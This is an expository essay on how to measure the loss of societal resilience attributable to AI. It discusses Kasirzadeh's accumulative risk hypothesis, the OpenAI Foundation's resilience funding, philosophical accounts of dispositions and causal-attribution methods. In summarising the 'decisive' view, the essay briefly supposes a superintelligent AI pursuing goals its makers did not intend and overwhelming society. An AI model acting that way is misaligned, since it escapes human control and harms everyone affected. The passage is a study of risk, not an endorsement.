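# Measuring loss of societal resilience attributable to AI

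## What it means for AI to weaken a society's resilience

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions going and recover. In a resilient society, hospitals keep treating patients through an epidemic, banks keep paying out through a recession, and most things work again after a year or two. Some AI risk researchers think that AI could gradually weaken this capacity. The weakening would come from many AI systems together, and it would mostly go unnoticed until a shock of a familiar size, which the society would once have withstood, did far more damage than anyone expected.

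That is an empirical claim, so it should be possible to check. Doing so requires a measure of resilience, a way to separate AI's part in a decline from other causes, and results that arrive early enough to act on. It is far from clear that anyone has all three today.

### The accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a detailed version of the claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper concerns the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of disruptions, none very severe, that together weaken the systems a society depends on until a triggering event brings "unrecoverable collapse." Under the decisive hypothesis, which she considers the conventional view, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal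 its makers did not intend. On that view, a society's resilience hardly matters, because such a system would overwhelm a strong society about as easily as a weak one.

Kasirzadeh takes her account of the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole act on one another. In her account, different AI systems cause local disturbances, which spread along particular connections because each kind of AI affects some parts of society and not others. Where the disturbances meet, they amplify one another. As they accumulate, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the existing trouble than to fade. The hypothesis requires recovery to get harder, which distinguishes it from a list of AI's harms, because a society could suffer many harms and still recover from each as quickly as before.

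She sketches the path as a jagged line, with local recoveries but fragility rising overall, and she puts no dates on it. This makes the loss of resilience hard to measure, because an observer who looked during one of the recoveries would see a society that was improving.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has reduced trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, years of disinformation hinder efforts to restore order, and governments with crises at home cannot coordinate a response.

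She offers this as a thought experiment. It doesn't illustrate her hypothesis very cleanly, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would badly hurt a healthy society too. The scenario leaves open how much of the damage comes from the attack and how much from the years of erosion before it. Her general claim is more demanding: once the systems are fragile enough, a modest disturbance should set off the cascade. A good test would compare how the same modest disturbance affects a society before and after the erosion.

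One objection she considers is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to how fast COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a worldwide disruption of economies and supply chains. This disagreement matters little for measurement, because a country that needed ten years to recover from a recession, where it used to need three, would have suffered an important loss of resilience even if it were in no danger of collapse.

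The other objection, that the build-up of many small disruptions may be too complicated to track, matters more here. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share data with the rest, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She grants that such monitoring still needs a good deal of development. But her answer shows only that monitoring would be valuable, and the objection was about whether it would work.

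She also does not say how much erosion is too much. The hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, levels of accumulated damage beyond which society no longer recovers. She lists what would go into setting them (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgment and continual monitoring) but leaves that work outside her paper. She also considers it an open question which early signals would show that a threshold was near. So someone who notices growing court backlogs or falling trust in newspapers cannot tell from the hypothesis alone whether the change is alarming or trivial.

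### Shocks, buffers and indicators

A shock is a disturbance that tests a society's capacity to cope, such as a pandemic, recession, cyberattack or outage. A buffer is a reserve that absorbs some of the shock, such as savings, spare staff, stockpiles or unused capacity. Buffers look like waste in years without shocks, so managers trying to save money often cut them first.

An indicator is something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can observe directly. Resilience has to be measured this way because it shows only under shock. Indicators can be misleading. For example, a hospital may report plenty of empty beds but have no nurses to staff them, in which case it has no spare capacity despite the bed count.

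Three domains matter most for the evidence on AI, and each has its own buffers.

- **Institutions** are bodies such as courts, hospitals and benefits offices. A buffer here is the group of trained caseworkers whom a benefits office can move onto new claims when unemployment jumps.
- **Information systems** are the means by which people find out what is true, among them news outlets, reference sites and official statistics. One buffer is a local newsroom with enough reporters to go and check a rumor during a flood.
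- **Economic buffers** are the reserves of households, firms and governments. The plainest case is a family with savings to cover three months' rent after a lost job.

Kasirzadeh instead divides society into economic, political and military subsystems, but also argues that they depend on one another. For example, a false rumor that a bank is about to fail can drain its reserves in a day, and a regulator whom nobody believes will have trouble stopping the run.

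AI could also increase a society's buffers. If software takes over routine claims, a benefits office might keep its caseworkers and have more slack than before, or it might let half of them go and have less. Because the same software can lead to either outcome, any sound measure of AI's effect on resilience has to be able to show gains as well as losses.

### Three questions for any piece of evidence

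Is resilience falling? Is AI a cause? And does anyone find out early enough to act?

Suppose the backlog at a benefits office doubles in four years. The office may have lost capacity, or it may have the same capacity and twice as many claims. Resilience has clearly fallen only if capacity has. If it has, the office may have cut staff because it bought an AI system or because the legislature cut its budget, and telling these causes apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. Even a correct diagnosis may come too late to help in the next recession if the figures are published eighteen months late and a new caseworker needs two years of training.

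How early a warning must come depends on how long the buffer takes to restore. A government can send households money within weeks, but replacing a generation of experienced nurses or reporters takes many years, so a warning about losing them has to come long before trouble starts.

A study can answer one of these questions well without answering the others. A careful experiment may establish that AI caused some change, but not whether the change makes society more fragile. A long statistical series may show a clear decline without revealing its cause.

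### The money already committed

All this has practical importance because organizations are spending money on the problem. The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the Foundation's own statement of its program, Zaremba writes that the Foundation expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead."

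The pledged sum covers AI resilience together with life sciences and curing disease, and Zaremba does not say how much will go to resilience. The trade journalist Woollaston (2026) assigns all of it to resilience in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, but the Foundation's statement does not support this. The news outlet WTOP noted that the pledge came without a time frame.

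The nearer-term sums are smaller. Zaremba said the first resilience grants, which the Foundation was then finalizing, would total more than $130 million. A separate program on jobs and the economy, which the Foundation considers part of the same broad agenda, starts with $250 million. OpenAI announced at least $1 billion for all its programs together over the following year.

The OpenAI Foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists a stake worth about $167 billion and grants of about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites a copy obtained by *The New York Times*. Its grantmaking has since sped up. In early December 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had committed $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred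 million dollars. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a separate promise by the company to provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, beginning in the United States.

Zaremba names four areas to fund first: defenses against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement for *Head of Econ Lab* defines AI resilience as helping society "absorb, adapt to, and benefit from" increasingly capable AI. Under this definition, AI is the shock. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, AI mainly reduces society's capacity to handle shocks of any kind. A program could therefore succeed by the Foundation's definition without addressing her concern. For example, a hospital could have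 excellent protection against AI-assisted hackers but a staff who can no longer do their jobs when the software goes down.

The term is used even more loosely in wider discussion. Woollaston asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" means, and they did not entirely agree. People who run backups use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something, while people in governance associate it with proof for regulators.

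Zaremba compares the task to how societies learned to live with fire, through hydrants, fire departments and building codes. This is a good comparison, but fires are common and a city can count them, so it can find out whether its hydrants and codes help. Zaremba's statement includes no comparable count for AI. The Foundation can count the water utilities it has helped secure and the studies it has funded, but without a measure of resilience, nobody can show whether this work has made society better able to withstand a shock or whether the money was wasted.

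Writing about the Foundation's economic program in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge that "we still don't have good ways to answer fundamental questions" about AI and the economy. Part of the $250 million is for independent measurement and forecasting. They also raise the possibility of taxes or dividends that adjust to indicators such as job displacement or the share of income that goes to workers. An inaccurate indicator would then do harm, either by raising taxes unnecessarily or by leaving people without support when they needed it.

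Interest in societal resilience extends beyond one funder. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a chapter on societal resilience that begins with monitoring the AI ecosystem. According to the CADE project's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report concludes that safeguards on AI systems must be combined with better detection tools and stronger institutions.

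### The kinds of evidence

Conceptual argument comes first because it establishes what a measure of resilience must capture and what it would take to attribute a decline to AI. Composite indices, which scale and combine many indicators into a single score, are the most direct attempt to measure how resilient a country is. Monitored series track one quantity over time, such as an institution's backlog or labor's share of income. Both mainly show whether something is getting worse.

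Comparisons provide more useful evidence of AI's role. Natural experiments use real events that changed some people's exposure to AI but not others', for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The cases here involve knowledge sites and news. Other studies compare workers and firms that are more exposed to AI with those that are less so. A more direct approach is to take AI away from people who have grown used to it and see what they can still do.

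Stress tests put an institution through a simulated or staged shock to try to find weaknesses before a real shock exposes them. Statistical warning signs are the most ambitious approach. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a breakdown, and if societies do the same, the slowing might be visible in advance.

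## Why resilience shows itself only under shock

Resilience is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that concerns how a thing would behave in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The usual example is fragility. A wine glass that sits unbroken in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time, even though it behaves no differently from a steel cup on the same shelf.

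Countries can look alike in the same way. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 a year and spend all of it, and neither can borrow. One holds reserves of 30 and the other holds 5. Both pay their teachers and keep their hospitals open, and their budgets and services would look identical even over twenty good years. Then a recession cuts each country's income by 10 a year for two years, so each needs an extra 20 to keep spending 100 a year. The first takes it from reserves and has 10 left. The second runs out of reserves halfway through the first year and ends up 15 short.

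### Why surviving a shock proves less than it seems

In philosophy, the simple conditional analysis defines a disposition by what would happen under a given condition. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when something struck it. Likewise, a society is resilient to recessions if and only if it would keep its essential functions going, and recover, when a recession came. If the analysis were right, a measurer could just look up what happened in the last recession.

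Most philosophers now think the simple analysis is wrong, and the counterexamples carry over to societies. C.B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts. The wire is live, meaning that it has the disposition to conduct electricity on contact, but the device would stop it from conducting. Martin called such a device a fink. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, pointed out that a fast circuit breaker can act as a fink, provided the harm takes a little time. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, gives an everyday example in which someone douses a flammable object with water before it can catch fire.

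Social harms often take weeks or months to develop, which leaves time for a fink, a change that the shock triggers and that removes the fragility before it can cause a failure. For example, a benefits office might have too few caseworkers to handle a jump in claims. When a recession causes that jump, the legislature drops the interview requirement within days, so each claim takes ten minutes instead of an hour. The office copes, even though it was fragile when the recession began. If the interviews come back after the recession, the office will be fragile again.

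A mask, by contrast, leaves the weakness in place and blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is as fragile as ever, but a knock won't break it. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) uses the word "antidote" for the same thing, from the case of someone who swallows poison but survives because of a drug taken earlier, which leaves the poison itself unchanged.

Emergency rescues often hide a lack of resilience. Suppose a lender covers the second state's shortfall of 15. Schools stay open in both states, but the second is worse off than before, with no reserves and a debt of 15, and it will fail in the next recession if the lender refuses to help again. Someone who looks only at services will conclude that both states came through equally well.

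Finks can also hide fragility until a shock comes. Lewis notes that a thing may lack a disposition until the stimulus brings it on. A hospital with a full nursing staff looks ready for an epidemic, but the epidemic makes the nurses ill. A firm may count a generous credit line as a buffer, but its bank will cancel the credit line as soon as the firm's income falls.

A past shock is good evidence only if somebody finds out why the society survived it or failed. Lewis's example of HIV shows how easily an observer could get the reason wrong. In his simplified account, HIV disables the defenses against other infections, and those infections kill the person. We still call HIV lethal, even though it doesn't directly attack the processes that keep a person alive. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI would similarly weaken a society's defenses. A recession or a cyberattack would then do the visible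 damage, and AI would not appear in a record of immediate causes.

### Whose resilience is it?

Lewis repaired the simple analysis by adding a condition. On his account, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. B must also include all of the thing's own properties that help cause the response. This account handles finks because the live wire still counts as live if it would conduct while keeping B, even though the device would remove B.

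The repair may not work for masks. The packed glass keeps its structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison is something that kills when a person swallows it without its antidote. Similarly, one could describe the second state as fragile to a recession without a rescue. Bird doubts that this works in general, because nobody could list every possible antidote. But a partial list is still useful for measurement, because it makes sense to ask how a state would fare without its usual lender even if nobody can foresee every other source of help.

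Lewis's word "intrinsic" also matters because protection can come from outside. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says that the protective disposition belongs to the brother. Many places are protected in a similar way. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, observe that when drought strikes a region, the state commonly brings in resources from outside. The region persists only through this subsidy, and if many regions depend on the same help, the state's own resilience comes into doubt.

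A measure of resilience should take outside help into account, since disaster relief is one of the main purposes of government. But the measurer has to decide whether the score describes the region or the country, and then check whether the same shock would hit the helper. This check is especially important with AI because, if it weakens many societies in similar ways at around the same time, the helpers may weaken along with those who rely on them.

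### Measuring the causal basis

A sensible reply is that an engineer can tell a window is fragile without breaking it, by measuring the thickness of the pane and looking for cracks. The property B in Lewis's account is what philosophers call the causal basis of a disposition, and it exists before anything strikes the glass. In the two-state example the basis is the reserves, and an auditor who opened the books would have predicted the outcome correctly. The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition must have a causal basis. In a deterministic world, if a blow would break an object, something about the object must combine with the blow to make it break.

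The reply is right within limits, and composite indices of resilience depend on it, but glass is an unusually easy case. People learned which features make glass fragile by breaking a lot of it, and the glasses in Lewis's example come from a production line of identical ones, so breaking one shows how fragile the others are. By contrast, there are only around two hundred countries, all different, and some kinds of severe shock have hit only a few of them in living memory.

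Resilience also has many bases, and which of them matters depends on the shock. Bird makes the equivalent point about poisons. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but does nothing against a cobra bite, because the venom kills in another way. Reserves of 30 are a good buffer in a recession but nearly useless when a cyberattack shuts down the payroll system for six weeks. Clerks who can still run the payroll by hand would help then. If the poorer state has kept such clerks and the richer one has let them go, the ranking of the two states reverses.

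For this reason, Carpenter and his co-authors insist that any measurement must specify the resilience "of what to what." Their study of Australian rangelands shows how much the first "what" can matter. Shrubs spread, wool prices fell, and many sheep farmers had to leave the land, so the rangelands were in serious trouble as a system for producing wool. But goats eat some of the shrubs, and demand for goat meat was growing, so farmers began to switch to goats, and Carpenter's team expected grazing as a whole to prove resilient. An analyst of news could likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the first "what" was newspapers or people's ability to find out what is true.

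They also distinguish resilience in a narrow sense, how far a system can move before it tips into another state, from resistance, how little a given force moves it. A society needs both. Suppose the same world recession costs the state with reserves of 30 an extra 20 a year, because it depends on a single export. It costs the state with reserves of 5 only 2 a year. Over two years the first needs 40 and fails, while the second needs 4 and gets through. So even for a single kind of shock, the size of a buffer means little without an estimate of how hard the shock would hit.

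### Surrogates for resilience

Ecologists have studied this problem longer than AI researchers have, and their best example is a lake. Many lakes in North America's farming regions can settle into either a clear state or one murky with algae, depending largely on the nutrient phosphorus. At low levels, most of the phosphorus stays locked in the mud. Above a threshold, algae grow, die and rot, and the rotting uses up the oxygen near the bottom. The mud then releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The resilience of the clear state is the gap between the clear lake's normal phosphorus level and the threshold. A storm that raises phosphorus by more than this gap will turn the lake murky.

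That definition is exact, but the gap is very hard to measure in a real lake. Carpenter and his co-authors therefore recommend measuring the phosphorus in the surrounding farm soil instead. As it builds up, the gap narrows and heavy rain washes larger pulses of phosphorus into the lake. Soil phosphorus changes slowly, and government agencies often measure it anyway.

Resilience may be impossible to measure directly, because detecting a threshold usually means crossing it. In *Surrogates for resilience of social-ecological systems*, Carpenter, Westley and Turner (2005) acknowledge this by calling a stand-in measure of resilience a "surrogate". They suggest looking for surrogates by building models, studying a system's history, comparing cases and asking the people involved.

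A surrogate for social resilience would have to be a slowly changing variable that determines how large a shock an institution can take. The number of staff who can do the work without software is a plausible candidate. Current output is a poor one because it can stay good until the institution fails, much as a lake's water can stay clear until the lake abruptly turns murky.

The lakes also show how long the search can take. Even with a measurable chemical and thousands of lakes to compare, researchers needed several decades to establish the role of phosphorus, and the build-up in soils became clear only decades after scientists first described the widespread decline of lakes. AI is changing far faster than that, and researchers do not yet have an equivalent of phosphorus. Carpenter and his co-authors warn that surrogates also go out of date as the system changes. For example, caseworkers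 per thousand claims may be a good measure of a benefits office's capacity today and a bad one after software has taken over most of the claims. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015), many existing attempts to measure resilience have little relationship to it.

### Resilience to one shock or to any shock

All the examples so far concern specified resilience, which Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) define in *Resilience Thinking* as the resilience of a particular part of a system to a particular kind of shock. General resilience is resilience to shocks of all kinds, including new ones. The two can conflict, and Folke and colleagues warn that strengthening one part against one disturbance may make the system less resilient elsewhere. A hospital makes this trade when it pays for better cybersecurity by employing fewer nurses.

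The accumulative hypothesis is mostly about general resilience, since in Kasirzadeh's account the final trigger could be almost anything. General resilience is much harder to measure. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) lists conditions that favor it, among them reserves, diversity, monitoring, leadership, trust and modularity (a structure of partly separate units, so that trouble in one need not spread). Reserves can be counted, but it is much less clear how to measure leadership, or how much trust makes up for a missing reserve.

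The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose that one object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. One could similarly define general resilience as the proportion of possible shocks that a society would survive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is extremely hard to say what such a proportion means, because there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others. Any single score for general resilience therefore depends on a judgment about which shocks matter most, even if its makers never state that judgment.

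### Gross and net loss

Even if well-chosen surrogates are falling, resilience may not be, because people notice problems and repair them. The gross loss is what has gone, and the net loss subtracts what people have repaired or replaced. If a benefits office loses 40 experienced caseworkers, trains 25 new ones and buys software that does the work of 20, it has a gross loss of 40 but a net gain of 5. When the software goes down, however, the office is 15 caseworkers short.

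*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh's account neglects repair, as does one by Kulveit and colleagues in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that both include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the damage. He thinks it is implausible that people would watch their society decline without much opposition, given how they have responded to disruptive technology before. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and, more recently, the screenwriters whose union bargained for rules on AI. He also expects the outcome to vary by region. The European Union's tradition of job protection and social security, for example, may help it absorb job losses from AI.

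A defender of the gradual scenarios could reply that Kasirzadeh's path does include local recoveries, so the charge that it leaves out everything that slows the damage is a little too strong. More importantly, resisting damage does not necessarily repair it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that future conflicts over AI could turn violent. Violent conflict uses up savings, trust and the attention of governments, all of which a society needs in a crisis. Conflict might therefore make the decline less smooth without making it any shallower.

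Repair also depends on the same capacities that are said to be eroding. A public that cannot agree on what is happening will struggle to organize a response, and an agency that has lost its experienced staff will struggle to train new ones. New damage can also offset real repairs. At Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, managers finished diverting sewage in 1971, but phosphorus from farms and spreading suburbs replaced what they had removed, and the lake hardly improved. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since the next society may not correct its course as some past ones did.

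On balance, the critique shows that a falling buffer doesn't prove falling resilience. It doesn't show that repair will keep up, which is an empirical question that history alone can't settle. The possibility of repair also makes it hard to judge a monitoring program afterwards, because if a warning leads people to rebuild their reserves and the collapse never comes, the warning will look like a false alarm.

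### Four ways to measure it anyway

The most direct way to measure resilience is to wait for real shocks and study what happens. This is also the slowest way, and each time researchers have to work out how much of the result was due to rescues and hurried rule changes. Composite indices try to track the factors that make a society resilient, which can give earlier results, but only if they include the right factors for the shocks that eventually come.

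An institution can also stage a shock, in a simulation or by switching something off for a day. The shock has to be small enough to be safe, so it may leave out whatever makes a large one dangerous.

The remaining option is to check whether recovery from small, frequent disturbances, such as a brief outage or a bad week of flu, is getting slower. This does no extra damage and doesn't require a complete list of bases. But it assumes that small disturbances test the same capacity as large ones, which is not always true. If the two states in the example had lost an income of 2 for a single year, both would have covered the loss from reserves, and their services would not have differed.

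## What it takes to attribute a decline to AI

The effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Greenland, Robins and Pearl describe this counterfactual approach as common in philosophy, statistics and epidemiology, although about three centuries of debate have produced only limited agreement on how to define a cause. Suppose a benefits office pays 70% of its claims on time and would have paid 85% on time without AI. AI has then lowered the on-time rate by 15 percentage points. Nobody can look up the 85% the way they can the 70%, because the office did not process those claims without AI.

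Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a cause by looking at a similar case that the cause didn't affect. A drug trial creates such cases by randomly assigning half the patients to a placebo. But AI reached courts, newspapers and households across the United States at about the same time, either directly or through the people they deal with. It has also reached comparable countries, so there is no similar society without AI to compare with the United States. The closest comparison is the United States in 2019, which differed in many other ways.

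"Without AI" is also vague. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* measures an exposure's effect against a baseline level of that exposure. Zero is the natural baseline for smoking, but for AI it would mean removing the fraud detection that banks have relied on for years. Other possible baselines are AI frozen at its 2022 level and adoption at half the actual speed, which may be the only one a government could bring about. AI's estimated effect could be large against one of these baselines and close to nothing against another.

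### AI has no single dose

Exposure to AI has no standard unit, so estimates of it depend on what a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right, because most firms are tiny, while large firms employ most people and adopt AI more often. But a study would treat the country as mostly unexposed if it used the lowest figure and mostly exposed if it used the highest.

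The wording of a question matters nearly as much. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services," and then it began asking about any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), although actual use had not suddenly surged. A researcher who overlooked the new wording might wrongly attribute a decline that winter to the apparent jump in AI use. Surveys also disagree on the direction of the trend. In November 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) listed two surveys in which use of generative AI at work was still rising and one in which it had fallen.

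Usage logs record what people do with AI, but they cover only the users of a particular product. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, though they make up only 3.4% of American employment. Yin and Ogut then repeated an analysis of employment several times, changing only the logs used to measure exposure to AI. With the earliest consumer logs, a standard increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest consumer logs, the fall was 0.22 points, and with enterprise logs, greater exposure was associated with a rise in employment. Logs also reveal little about workers whom AI has displaced, because those workers no longer appear in them.

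Spending on AI is a third possible measure of dose. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian uses data from the payments firm Ramp to track what businesses pay AI companies. Kharazian acknowledges that this probably misses businesses that get Google's Gemini free with other software.

The dose that matters for resilience is how far an institution depends on AI, and none of these measures quite captures it. An office where everybody uses a chatbot to polish emails has high adoption but could easily work without it. Another office might have a single AI system that decides every claim, with only two employees who ever log in. Few workers there would report using AI in a survey, but the office would stop functioning if the system went down.

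### Other causes move at the same time

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than it had in decades and many institutions were still recovering from the pandemic. If a hospital lost a fifth of its nurses over the next two years, they might have left because of exhaustion or better pay elsewhere, or a manager might have cut their jobs expecting new software to do the work. Someone who simply compared staffing before and after the release would attribute the whole loss to AI. A decline in the labor share of income is also hard to attribute to AI, because the share was already falling in the United States before generative AI existed.

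Comparing heavy users of AI with light users can also mislead, because institutions choose whether to adopt it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that a careless definition of attribution could lead someone to attribute heart disease to doctor visits. Like patients, struggling institutions may turn to AI because they already have a problem. If the courts with the worst backlogs automate first, AI will appear to cause backlogs. Harm that AI is causing may also be hidden if the first courts to automate are the best funded, since their money can make up for it.

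The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. The effect of higher interest rates cancels out if they hurt both groups equally. The method requires that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which researchers can make plausible by showing that they did before AI was introduced. It also requires that AI not affect the comparison group.

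### Effects on people who don't use AI

Difference-in-differences underestimates the harm from AI when that harm spills over into the comparison group. For example, two equally large groups of towns might be scored out of 100 for how well their local services would cope with a shock. One group adopts AI, and its score falls by 6 points. The other group doesn't, but its score falls by 4 because people whom the first group's hospitals and benefits offices now fail come to it for help. If nothing else changes, AI has lowered the score by 6 points in the first group and by an average of 5 across the region. Difference-in-differences subtracts 4 from 6 and gives an estimate of 2 points for the first group. If the spillover had also been 6 points, the estimate would have been zero.

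Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out the general form of this bias and separates two effects. The direct effect is what happens to a place when it alone is exposed. The total effect is what happens when the whole program goes ahead, which is what a national government needs to know. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) likewise distinguishes the effect of treating one unit from the effect of treating its whole group, and notes that the difference is especially important when a policy expands. For example, a benefits office that automates can borrow caseworkers from neighboring offices in an emergency, but not if they have all automated too.

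Butts recommends comparison places far enough away to escape the spillover. The choice of comparison may explain why two studies of Empowerment Zones, an American program of incentives for businesses in poor neighborhoods, got different results. One study compared the zones with mostly distant neighborhoods and found significant reductions in poverty, while the other used neighborhoods within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the benefits spilled over the boundary.

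Distance helps much less with AI, because a fabricated video reaches San Francisco no faster than a town that has never bought an AI system, and a laid-off worker can apply for jobs anywhere. Butts accepts that the approach fails when an effect spreads through the whole economy.

Adding more comparison groups doesn't fix this, because comparisons between groups cannot detect a shift common to all of them (Wei 2026, *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*). In the example, an analyst sees only that one group of towns lost 6 points and the other lost 4. Every row below fits those observations.

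| Change without AI | AI's effect on exposed towns | AI's effect on unexposed towns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 |
| −4 | −2 | 0 |
| +3 | −9 | −7 |
| −7 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row AI helped everybody, and a recession or a round of budget cuts did all the damage.

Wei applies the method to an Arizona law that required employers to verify that their workers could legally work. An earlier study compared Arizona with other states and found that the law reduced the targeted group's share of Arizona's population by 1.5 percentage points. But some of the people who left or avoided Arizona may have gone to the comparison states. After allowing for this, Wei could not rule out the original estimate or an effect of zero, so the sign of the effect remained unknown.

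Comparisons are worst at detecting harm that falls on everybody, which is a serious problem for testing the accumulative hypothesis. The damage Kasirzadeh describes spreads from one part of society to another, so much of it would fall on everybody.

### Causes that work together

Suppose a benefits office has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. Either cutting its budget or replacing its experienced staff with AI would raise the chance to 3%. Doing both would raise it to 8%, because the office would have neither people who can do the work by hand nor the money to hire some quickly.

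The office has both the AI and the budget cut, and its risk is 8%. Without the AI, its risk would be 3%, so the AI accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points, or 62.5%. Without the budget cut, its risk would also be 3%, so the cut accounts for 62.5% too, and the two shares add up to 125%.

The arithmetic is correct, because most of the risk comes from the two causes combined. Removing either one removes that combined risk, so each gets full credit for it. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives a similar example of an imaginary group with 35 cases of disease, where removing smoking would prevent 30 and removing asbestos would prevent 25. This happens with real data too. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites a global study in which five risk factors for death from esophageal cancer had shares totaling 115.8%, even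 before counting any other causes.

Lee and Wu propose a scheme in which the shares always add up to 100%, because the combination of causes gets its own share. For the benefits office, it would assign 25% of the risk to background causes, 12.5% to AI alone, 12.5% to the budget cut alone and 50% to the two together. This is a much better description, but it doesn't settle how to divide the last 50% between AI and the budget cut. The scheme also assumes that neither cause ever prevents the harm and that exposure stays roughly constant over the period. Neither assumption holds for AI, since the same software can free up caseworkers or replace them, and its use changes every year.

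So AI's effect on the office's risk depends on the budget. It adds one point when the budget is intact and five when it is not. A software company could truthfully quote the first figure and a union the second. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. A careful study of well-funded years might therefore find AI nearly harmless and badly underestimate the harm it would do in the next recession.

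### Two fields that do attribute harm

Epidemiologists and climate scientists regularly estimate how much of a risk is due to one cause. They use essentially the same formula, 1 − P0/P1, where P1 is the risk with the cause and P0 is the risk without it. Epidemiologists call the result the attributable fraction, and climate scientists call it the fraction of attributable risk. The benefits office's 62.5% is 1 − 3/8. The two fields differ mainly in how they find P0.

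Epidemiologists can usually observe what happens without an exposure, because some people escape it. Lee and Wu studied deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, where smoking and chewing betel quid both raise the risk. About 46% of the men did neither, and their death rate served as the baseline. Lee and Wu attributed 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone and 27.1% to the combination. The last two add up to 45.6%, the share of deaths expected to be prevented if everyone stopped chewing. The comparison is also easier because one man's chewing doesn't raise his neighbor's risk of cancer.

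Large unexposed groups are much harder to find for AI. At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But at least half use it in only 40% of occupations, so researchers can still compare occupations with heavier use to those with lighter use.

Climate scientists face the same difficulty as anyone studying a whole society, because there is only one Earth and all of it is exposed. They get P0 from a physical model, by simulating the climate many times with human greenhouse gas emissions and many times without, and counting how often a given extreme occurs. If a severe heat wave occurs in 4% of simulated years with emissions and 1% without, the fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. This means that emissions quadrupled the chance of such a heat wave, not that they supplied three-quarters of its heat.

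The method works because a world without emissions would have the same laws governing how gases absorb radiation and how air and water move. Researchers can also test their models against many decades of weather records. The dose of carbon dioxide is clear too, because its concentration is nearly the same everywhere and instruments can measure it directly. Even so, the results are more reliable for heat waves than for storms.

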